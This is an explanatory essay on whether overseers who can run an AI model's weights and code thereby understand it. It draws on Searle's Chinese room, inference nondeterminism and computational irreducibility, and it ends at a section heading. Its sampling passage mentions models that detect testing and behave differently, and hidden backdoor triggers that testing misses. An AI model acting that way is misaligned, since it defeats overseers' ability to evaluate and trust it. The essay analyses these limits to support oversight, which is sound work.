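# Does being able to run an AI's computation give overseers an understanding of it?

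## What an overseer gets from weights, code and the power to run them

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a complete description of how it computes, in the form of its weights (the numbers that define it) and the code that uses them, and has machines that can run it on any input. Overseers, the people, teams or trusted AI systems who judge whether an AI is safe to use, can therefore carry out every step of its computation and record every intermediate result. They may still be unable to predict what it will do on future inputs, or to tell whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Philosophers have long asked how far being able to run a system amounts to understanding it. The best-known case is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The question also matters in practice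 to anyone who must approve an AI system for use.

### How a neural network computes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which process lists of numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to each sum (for instance, replacing negative results with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. For example, weights of 2 and −1 turn the inputs 3 and 4 into 2, because 6 − 4 = 2. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs score well. After that, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing an input, and they change with every input. A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, from input to output.

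A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. One run of the network, called a forward pass, then gives a probability for every token that could come next. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most likely tokens were "know" (49.75%), "have" (43.91%) and "need" (3.18%). The software either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

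In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which a processor can execute but a person can hardly read. The activations correspond to the program's memory while it runs. Someone who has only the compiled file can run it immediately. Working out what it does is harder, because compilation has removed the names that told programmers what each variable stood for, and a trained network never had such names.

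### Black-box and white-box access

How much an overseer can do depends on the kind of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs, sending them to the system and analysing the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how much an output would shift if a given number inside the model changed slightly. The paper counts source code, training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. But nobody can run a model from its weights alone, so in this report white-box access includes the code.

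A white-box overseer can stop a forward pass after any layer, record the activations, overwrite one of them, let the pass finish and compare the result with the original. The overseer can also use gradients to search for inputs that produce harmful outputs, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a hidden ability appears. A black-box tester can do none of this. Outside assessors of the most advanced models often have only black-box access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) even that depends on the developer's discretion. An overseer who holds the weights and can run them is therefore about as well placed as anyone currently is.

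The scale of the computation limits how much of it such an overseer can follow in person. Simulating a model, or running it, means carrying out every step of its computation on a chosen input, by hand or on a chip. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the standard estimate of about two operations per parameter (here, a weight) for each token in a forward pass, one multiplication and one addition. Only active parameters count, since some models use only part of their weights for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. At one operation per second, without breaks, one token would take about 6,300 years, and a 500-token reply would take more than three million. These figures are slightly low, because attention, which relates tokens to one another, adds operations that involve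 no weights. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations per second could in principle finish the token in a fifth of a millisecond. Overseers therefore use machines to simulate models, and a human sees at most a small part of the record.

### Why a replay may differ from the original

A machine replay does not always reproduce the first run bit for bit. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme case in which adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> yields 0, while doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, split long sums into pieces, and how they split them depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the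 number of requests the server handles together).

In the Thinking Machines Lab article, Horace He measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The software always chose the most likely token, so no random sampling was involved, yet the requests produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The cause was the batch size, which varies with server load. When he replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

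Such differences matter most when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a second run on the same question gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, which reversed the choice, and everything after that token could then diverge. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The variation on that test disappeared at higher numerical precision.

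Failure to reproduce a run exactly looks like a record-keeping problem more than a limit on what running a model can reveal. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, obtained bit-for-bit matches with unmodified software by holding the chip model, software versions, number format and batch size fixed, except in a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also built an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a GPU's results, and checked it on a full forward pass of a four-billion-parameter model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, made the layers that do most of the arithmetic give identical bits on three generations of GPU.

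But the record has to be thorough. Where software picks tokens by random draw, the overseer must also fix the seed that generates the draws, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed does not prevent rounding differences. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model silently inserts the current date into the instructions that precede every prompt. When their test runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave diverging results, and the divergence looked exactly like a hardware effect.

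### What "understanding" could mean

If the records are in order and the replay is perfect, an AI system partly satisfies one established definition of a transparent model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines simulatability as a person's ability to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits allow it to vary by only a few orders of magnitude. A large language model would take a person 6,300 years per token, so it fails on any reading. Very deep decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and linear models with too many inputs also fail, though people often assume these kinds of model are inherently understandable. Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires that each input,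 parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Having a machine run the calculations for the overseer does not provide those explanations.

An online essay, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objects that simulatability rules out any system better than its reader, because a person who could work through the procedure in reasonable time and reach the same decision would already be as good as the system. Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by playing out many possible continuations, would count as uninterpretable, although programmers know precisely how it works. The essay proposes a different test, in which someone studies the algorithm for a few hours and must then be able to run it without the source code, using a pen, blank paper and unlimited time. Tree search passes this test, but a neural network fails because nobody can memorize billions of weights.

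The objection to requiring simulatability for understanding succeeds. The replacement test is also imperfect. Nobody could memorise a huge decision tree, even if every question in it were in plain English, so the test measures length as well as obscurity. But it does check for a description short enough to remember and apply to a new case, which an overseer needs and a replay of the computation doesn't provide.

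Philosophers of science met the same difficulty with computer simulations of climate and other complex systems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if that person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. If the relevant elements are the individual operations, a large model is essentially opaque to every human. The definition does not settle whether an overseer without human limits, such as a trusted AI that could take in the entire record of those operations, would understand the model by doing so.

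Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that knowing every step of a computation would not give someone an understanding of it. He imagines a "super-scientist Susan" who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked each one. Susan may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know all the values at the step before, without grasping which of those earlier values was the reason. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if one step had come out differently. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted by Humphreys, describes a similar situation, in which a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" with nothing on it marked as turbulence or temperature.

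An overseer with white-box access avoids part of Susan's handicap. Beisbart allows that she could answer a question about a changed step by doing a new calculation, and the overseer can do this by changing the number and running the model again. Each run answers one "what if" question, but the overseer still doesn't grasp the connections that would let them answer the next one without another run.

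The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which help identify what an overseer still lacks. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn a system's inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. White-box access gives an overseer almost full run transparency, as the work on replays shows, and lets them inspect the code. But it does not by itself reveal the algorithm that training has put into the weights. Creel notes that someone with an image and the weights of a small network could trace every neuron's response through to the final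 label and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

Creel also explains why tracing more runs is not enough to understand a program. Anyone might be able to follow one path, such as one that stops at once with an error message, but that would hardly make the program transparent. Following every path is impossible when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Olah similarly notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Programmers cope with this in ordinary software because the code is a finite description that covers all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description, Olah writes, "if we can somehow understand them". Olah is fairly hopeful because people do eventually make sense of compiled programs as large as an operating system. The disagreement is about whether a trained network has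 a shorter description in terms that people can use. That is not guaranteed, since some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their exact outcome faster than by running them.

### Four questions for an overseer

Prediction and the detection of misalignment call for different pieces of knowledge. Four questions separate them:

1. What will the system do on this input?
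2. What will it do across inputs that nobody has run?
3. What in the system causes this behaviour, and what would change it?
4. Does the system have a harmful tendency that nobody thought to test for?

The same questions apply to a man with a rulebook, a simulated computer chip and a commercial language model, so readers can compare the three cases.

An overseer who has the weights, the code, the input and a full record of settings can run the system and get exactly the output it would give. No theory of how the system works could predict that output more accurately. But the overseer needs the input in advance, and a model that browses websites or exchanges messages with people will receive inputs that do not exist at the time of testing.

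The overseer can only sample from the inputs that nobody has run. Suppose the overseer draws 10,000 inputs at random from real use, runs them all and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The overseer can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, a rate just under that bound still means about 300 failures a day. The bound is close to three divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to one failure a day would take three million runs without a failure, and someone or something would have to judge every output correctly.

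The calculation also assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the same mix as real inputs. Real use shifts as people find new purposes for a system, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. Some behaviour may appear only in response to a particular input, called a trigger. If the trigger is one string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is one of 10<sup>100</sup> possible strings, and random sampling will almost certainly never hit it. The bound of 3 in 10,000 still holds for ordinary traffic, but it does not limit how often someone who knows the string can produce the behaviour.

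Casper and colleagues therefore judge black-box testing unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, including hidden triggers of this kind. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also concludes that sampling alone cannot cover the input space efficiently. White-box access makes finding failures more likely, because overseers can use gradients to steer the search towards inputs that produce them. Finding such an input proves that the failure exists, but how much an overseer can conclude from finding none depends on how good the search was.

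The overseer can also investigate causes by changing a weight or an activation, rerunning the model and seeing precisely what that change does on that input. But a model with 100 billion weights has 100 billion single weights to change and about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> pairs, and the overseer must also choose the size of each change and the inputs to test it on. Choosing the few changes worth testing requires a hypothesis about what the parts do, and replaying the computation does not provide one.

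An overseer has even less information to start from when searching for a tendency they don't suspect. Every test needs an input and a standard for failure, and an overseer who hasn't imagined the tendency has no particular reason to choose the right ones. A run may expose the tendency by luck. The tendency may also leave traces in activations the overseer has already recorded, but these would be unlabeled among billions of other numbers.

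## People who carry out a program by hand

Philosophers have imagined people who could inspect every step of a thinking machine, and asked what they would learn. An early case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is the mill of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another", and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception cannot be mechanical, but this does not follow. Someone who toured a real flour mill without having heard of flour would also see only wheels and stones, even though milling is entirely mechanical. That visitor does not know what the parts are for, and looking at more of them may not help.

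In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program in plain English that a person carries out step by step, and wrote one that played chess. The operator would not need to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stood for moves. During the Second World War, Turing had written similar instructions for the clerks who did calculations for British codebreakers, and they did not need to know what their programs did either.

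In Anatoly Dneprov's short story *The Game* (1961), a professor named Zarubin persuades 1,400 young Soviet mathematicians to sit in marked sections of a stadium field, take binary numbers from a neighbour, do a small calculation and pass on the result. The narrator's job is to cut each number down to its first four digits. The next day Zarubin asks them what they were doing. Some guess that it was a test of their attention, others that it was a test of the reliability of binary codes. In fact they had acted as the parts of a Ural computer and translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knew, into Russian. The last word came out as nonsense, apparently because a bored student had left early. No participant could have noticed the error, since each saw only a few digits at a time. Reviewers who each check one fragment of an AI's work could miss a problem in the same way.

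One person in the story, Zarubin, does understand the computation. He wrote the program and gave the dictionary to the Russian team and the grammar rules to the Ukrainians, so he could tell that the garbled word meant someone had broken the rules. Nobody wrote the procedure that a trained neural network's weights carry out, so it has no author who understands it as Zarubin understood his program.

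Dneprov's characters also argue about whether the stadium as a whole was thinking. A student named Golovin objects that single neurons have no thoughts either, and that a thought is the joint product of many. Zarubin replies that the air would then have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to anyone present. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block raised a similar puzzle by imagining the people of China phoning one another in a pattern that copies the firing of neurons in somebody's brain. Each citizen calls the people on a list whenever their own phone rings. Block doubted that this "China brain" could be in pain when no citizen felt any.

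### Searle's room

The famous version is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His immediate target was programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it answer no, although the story never states this. Schank's programs could do the same because they stored information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that such a program literally understands the story and that its workings explain how people understand it.

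He then imagined doing the program's work himself. Someone locks him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read or even tell apart from Japanese. A second batch arrives with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. A third comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back in response. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. The people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules "a program", but he knows none of this. After enough practice, his answers look just like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and a reader outside would find both sets of answers equally good.

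Searle imagines carrying out a Chinese-language program by hand. He has everything a computer running the program would have, but he understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia puts the argument in two premises: if strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese, and Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The argument concludes that strong AI is false.

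Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand what they write, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided". An overseer has a different question, which is whether the operator understands the system. An overseer might safely approve a system that understands nothing if they can tell what it will do, and they might be unable to predict a system even if it understands everything. In *Searle's Inside Man*, Zinbiel complains that Searle uses one cognitive system, the operator, as a proxy for judging another, the room. This is a serious objection to Searle's conclusion about the room, but it doesn't apply to a conclusion about the operator.

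### What the replies imply about the operator

Searle presented the argument at several universities before publishing it, and he answered the objections he met there. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The later virtual mind reply is that running the program may create a new agent, distinct from both the man and the whole system, much as a games console can run a character with abilities of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, supporters of both replies grant that the man does not understand Chinese. Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, reports a "virtual consensus" among Searle's critics that the man's mental properties do not matter to the dispute, and argues against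 it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) starts from the man's ignorance, and takes Searle's challenge to be explaining how a system could understand when its symbol manipulator does not.

Searle and most of his critics agree that the man does not understand Chinese. In his position, this means that he cannot know what the answers are about, whether they are true or what they might lead a reader to do. He can describe the system's behaviour only as shapes following other shapes. The two sides therefore agree on the matter that concerns an overseer, which is whether the man understands what the system is doing.

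The virtual mind reply makes the operator seem even further from understanding what he runs. The philosopher David Cole imagines people outside the room asking it personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle, whose memories, beliefs and desires play no part in producing them. Cole adds that one program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, while each "speaker" denied knowing the other's language. If Cole is right that such a program creates minds, the operator is running two minds without knowing either of them. If he is wrong, the operator still cannot learn what attitudes the answers express by examining his own.

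Searle answered the systems reply by having the man memorise the rulebook and all the stored symbols and do the calculations in his head. The man now contains the whole system, yet he still does not know which symbol refers to hamburgers. Humphreys's definition of opacity left open whether an overseer without human limits would understand a model by taking in the full record of its operations. Searle's story suggests that memory alone would not be enough. Block and Cole reply that the result would resemble two people in one head, one of whom knows Chinese. Even so, the English speaker, who follows the rules, would learn nothing from the other.

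Searle's Chinese room argument is less convincing if the man following the rules is clever. When Searle restated it in 1982, he gave the man "a super memory and a super intelligence". Such a man would probably notice patterns in the symbols and might work out a good deal of what they mean. Searle's conclusion that the man doesn't understand Chinese holds if he only follows the rules, but it is much weaker if he also studies them.

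Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what words mean, and propose giving it a body with cameras and limbs. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols he receives would come from a television camera and some of those he hands out would drive the motors. He writes of his role, "I don't know what's going on". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which the giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle works through his instructions, and says that he would not be guilty, because he is not the agent committing the acts. That may be right, but an overseer's job is to find out what the robot is doing, and an operator could carry out every step of the program without finding out.

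In the brain simulator reply, which is the closest to a modern neural network, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, and the man looks up which valves to turn until an answer comes out. He can know the position of every valve and still not know the topic of conversation. John Haugeland offered a variant with a real brain, which Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett (1981) discuss in *The Mind's I*. A woman's neurons can no longer signal to one another, so a tiny and extremely fast demon runs between them and sets off each one at the right moment. Searle accepts that the woman still understands, because her neurons keep the right causal powers, but the demon needs to know nothing about her thoughts. So the operator's ignorance does not depend on whether the system has a mind.

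A few critics dispute even the claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Larry Hauser, for example, suggests that the man might understand it without being aware that he does. That may be so, but an overseer could not act on such understanding or report it to anyone.

### Size and speed

Hofstadter and Dennett accuse Searle of misleading his readers about scale. He begins with a program like Schank's, which a person could work through in days, weeks or months of extremely tedious work. He then switches to one that could pass for a Chinese speaker in any conversation, without mentioning that its rulebook would have to be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of pages. They argue that a reader who kept this in mind would see that nearly all the understanding must lie in those pages and almost none in the man following them.

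They compare such thought experiments to a device with five knobs, which set the simulation's material, level of detail and physical size, and the operator's size and speed. Searle chose paper, concepts, a room, a human being and one operation every few seconds. At that speed, answers arrive at "one per century (with luck)", so it is hard to identify with the Chinese speaker.

Their guesses hold up well against current models, except for the time per answer. At 500 weights per printed page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 200 million pages. A 500-token reply would take millions of years to work out by hand, far longer than the century they guessed.

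Dennett and Searle continued the argument in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Dennett objected to Searle's description of the system as a man and some "bits of paper", and suggested a man with the Library of Congress and its staff instead. Searle answered that size was irrelevant, because neither the man nor a system as large as the Library of Congress had any way to attach meanings to the symbols. Dennett later argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed itself matters, because if two machines ran the same program and one was a million times slower, only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. Tim Maudlin disagreed that slowness rules out thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than people would not show that people fail to understand their own languages.

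Whether or not these objections weaken Searle's argument about the room, they leave the operator in a worse position to understand the program. A man who dies before finishing the first token never sees an output, and he will have forgotten the early steps long before that. He also won't see how a rule on one page affects a rule on another. If, as the point about paper suggests, almost everything of interest is in the rulebook, overseers should spend their effort analysing it and carry out its instructions mainly to test what they think they have found.

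### Where an overseer is better placed

Searle's man is ignorant partly because the people outside withhold things from him. They know that the first batch of symbols describes restaurants and the third contains questions, and they could tell him so. The operator of Turing's paper machine would likewise learn a great deal from being told that the program plays chess. Overseers start with this kind of knowledge. They can read the language a model writes in, and they know what restaurants are. Unlike the man in the room, they can recognise false or dangerous answers. If a model controls a robot or a computer, they can record what it does there and match those actions to the numbers inside the model.

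Overseers can also question the system, which amounts to taking what Hofstadter and Dennett call the system's-eye view. But the system's account of itself is just another output. In a 2024 exchange reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words, then, when asked about Searle's argument, that it lacked genuine comprehension. An overseer would need another way to find out which answer, if either, described the model correctly.

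The numbers inside the model are harder to interpret, because nobody outside the room knows what they mean either. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compares a system made only of symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more unknown symbols. His problem is how symbols could mean something to the system itself. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed it at symbolic AI and thought it solvable, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks. An overseer only needs to know what the numbers reliably indicate, even if they mean nothing to the model.

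An overseer has better material than a dictionary for working out what a model's activations mean. The Alignment Forum post *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* describes an imaginary encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. The encyclopaedia is almost useless alone, but a short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable. An overseer can produce any amount of something like that bilingual text by feeding a model sentences whose meaning is known and recording the activations for each one. The overseer can also change one word in a sentence and see which activations change.

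Codebreakers work in much the same way, and their record is somewhat encouraging. *Solving Historical Dictionary Codes with a Neural Language Model* (2020) covers codes whose key is a book or dictionary. During the Second World War, German diplomats used a Spanish–German pocket dictionary to encode messages between Mexico and Germany. The US Coast Guard made a little progress on the intercepted messages but broke the code only after it obtained the dictionary. The paper presents an algorithm that attacks such codes without the key, using a model of the underlying language, and applies it to coded correspondence from the late 1700s.

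Codebreakers can usually recognize a wrong solution because they know the message is in a human language and the wrong solution produces gibberish. Overseers may lack this advantage. A network's activations need not correspond to anything people have a word for, and a mistaken interpretation of an activation may look sensible on the examples that suggested it. An overseer therefore has to test the interpretation on new inputs or by intervening in the model.

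The rulebook must arguably contain at least some general methods for an overseer to find. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that a room able to pass as a Chinese speaker must answer arithmetic questions about arbitrary numbers, and that there are infinitely many of these. A finite rulebook could not list all the answers, so it would have to include a way of calculating them. The argument is sound for an ideal room, but a real model may get long sums wrong, and then it could rely on a patchwork of partial methods. Even a correct method might be spread over millions of rules in a form no reader would recognise as arithmetic.

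Given these differences, only a narrower form of Searle's conclusion applies to overseers, which is that carrying out a program does not by itself teach anyone what its internal symbols stand for. Searle also claims that the operator cannot understand the answers, but overseers can read them. Overseers also don't need to accept that programs can never produce understanding. Searle holds that whatever meaning a computer's symbols appear to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. The programmers of Schank's hand-built programs knew much of what the symbols meant because they had chosen them, but an overseer of a trained network has to find an interpretation from scratch.

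### The man and the overseer on the four questions

The man in the room can produce the system's exact answer to a question in Chinese if he has enough time and makes no mistakes. He cannot say what the answer means, and, like Dneprov's mathematicians, he might not notice a mistake that any reader of the language would see. An overseer who runs a model on a machine gets the same answer in seconds and can read it.

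The man's rules cover every question that nobody has asked yet, but he has no idea what answers they will produce. He could not tell a restaurant owner whether the system would ever advise a diner to leave without paying, because he does not know that the system deals with restaurants. An overseer can at least state the question and try some examples, though running them does not show how the rules work together.

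The man could investigate causes by crossing out a rule and seeing which symbols change, but he would learn only that one squiggle had replaced another. The same experiment is far more informative for an overseer, who can see that an answer has changed from true to false and use this to test an idea about what the rule does. The man does have the advantage that his rules are in English, whereas the overseer's are numbers.

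Carrying out the program by hand would not reveal to the man any harmful tendencies that nobody had thought to test for. He could work inside the robot in Tokyo for years and have no reason to suspect anything. An overseer watching the robot would know something was wrong once it began smashing buildings. To know beforehand, they would have to recognise the plan in the symbols, and following the rules correctly would not help them do that.

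## Simple rules whose results must be computed step by step

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. The whole rule fits on one line, and the colours stand for nothing, unlike the symbols in Searle's room, which have meanings the man inside does not know. Even so, it may be impossible to say what the millionth row looks like without working out the rows before it. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems are like this, and some writers on AI safety have concluded from this that nobody can predict advanced AI.

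### A few rows by hand

The simplest automata have a single row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a rule for producing the next row below it. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly over it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 such lists, called the elementary rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight answers as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

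| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from one black cell with white on both sides, it gives:

```
Row 0        1
Row 1       111
Row 2      11001
Row 3     1101111
Row 4    110010001
```

The middle cell of row 2 has 111 above it, so it is white. The cell to its right has 110 above it and is also white, and the next has 100 and is black.

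The centre column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. It does not start to repeat in the first billion steps, according to *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019). It also passes the standard tests of randomness. Mathematica used the rule for many years to generate random integers, according to *Rule 30*, a page by the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

Reaching row *n* this way takes about *n*² cell updates, or a trillion for a million rows. Some rules have shortcuts. Rule 90, for example, makes a cell black when exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. If it starts from a single black cell, every row *n* that is a power of two has only two black cells, *n* places to the left and right of the centre. Anyone who knows this can write down row 1,024 without computing the 1,023 rows before it. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30.

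### What is proved and what is conjectured

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result that avoids computing the steps. He thinks such processes are common because of a conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that a person or AI predicting a system is also carrying out a computation, which is at most as sophisticated as the system's own, so the predictor cannot expect to "jump ahead" systematically. The philosopher of science Tabatabaei Ghomi objects in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) that Wolfram neither says precisely what counts as equal work nor gives a formal proof.

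Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, tried to supply the missing definition. They call a process irreducible if every program that gives the right answer for every *n* must, on its way to row *n*, produce a series of intermediate results from which another program could quickly recover each earlier row in turn. The program has to work for every *n* because the fastest program for one particular row just prints it. The intermediate results don't have to be the rows themselves, because a program might work with slightly altered rows and correct the last one at the end. They prove that no program for an irreducible process can be faster than the most efficient step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor.

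Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, including rule 30, rule 110 and the powers of two written in decimal, but do not prove that any particular process fits the definition. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, remark that it is unclear how many do. The powers of two look like a mistake, because repeated squaring goes from 2 to 2<sup>1,024</sup> in ten multiplications, skipping almost all the powers in between. For large powers, this takes less work than doubling one step at a time. As this example shows, a process can seem to have no shortcut only because nobody has thought of one.

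Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. So no single method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But many particular questions are easy to answer. For example, an all-white row stays white for ever.

Wolfram offers prizes for determining whether rule 30's centre column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in it, and whether finding its *n*th cell takes at least about *n* steps of work. All three questions were still open in September 2026, when two papers made partial progress. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that the column cannot settle permanently on one colour, but does not rule out any longer repeating pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that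 a machine with a fixed set of internal states needs at least 8,191 of them to output the cell's colour from the binary digits of the step number, read lowest first. This rules out only small shortcuts of one kind. Irreducibility is therefore still a conjecture even for rule 30, its best-known example.

### The case that AI is unpredictable

Wolfram applies the idea to AI. In an interview excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he says that people who place a system of constraints on AIs still won't know everything that will happen: "There will always be an unexpected consequence." He also agrees with the interviewer that no mathematical definition of alignment is possible, but his reason is that people want different things, which is unrelated to irreducibility. One reader replied that engineers and social scientists also deal with countless interacting variables and still make useful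 estimates. Wolfram is probably right that nobody will foresee every consequence, but an overseer mainly needs to foresee the few that would be disastrous.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The weak step is the inference that someone who can predict the decisions must be equally smart. Searle's man can produce a system's exact decisions with a rulebook and a pencil without becoming any smarter, and so can an overseer who runs a copy of a model. At best, the proof applies to someone who tries to predict the system by unaided thought. Yampolskiy still allows for statistical forecasts that beat chance,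 and concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in the essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, start from the observation that nobody can know a system is aligned without knowing what sort of outcomes it will bring about. They then argue that this kind of prediction may be impossible:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
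2. If a method existed for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system will act safely, the system could apply that method to itself and so predict the result of its deliberation with certainty.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

They support the second premise by arguing that a safety test would have to be simpler than the system it tests, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism much simpler than itself. They support the first premise only with the intuition that a decision depends on weighing the reasons and nothing can replace the weighing, which is close to saying that deliberation is irreducible.

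The first premise seems false for some of the facts that matter, such as limits on what the result can be. A chess program may search millions of positions before it moves, but if its last step discards illegal moves, anyone who reads the code can be certain, without running the search, that the chosen move will be legal. The program could check this about itself in the same way.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument fails for predictions that are only probable. People often predict their own choices fairly well, such as not having ice cream for dinner. They reply that when the stakes are existential, a probability is useful only with a proven margin of error, and nobody knows how to provide one for such systems. That demand is reasonable, but it no longer depends on the argument about self-prediction. In a shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, one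 of them calls the intuition-based argument inessential and relies on the theory of computation instead.

### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

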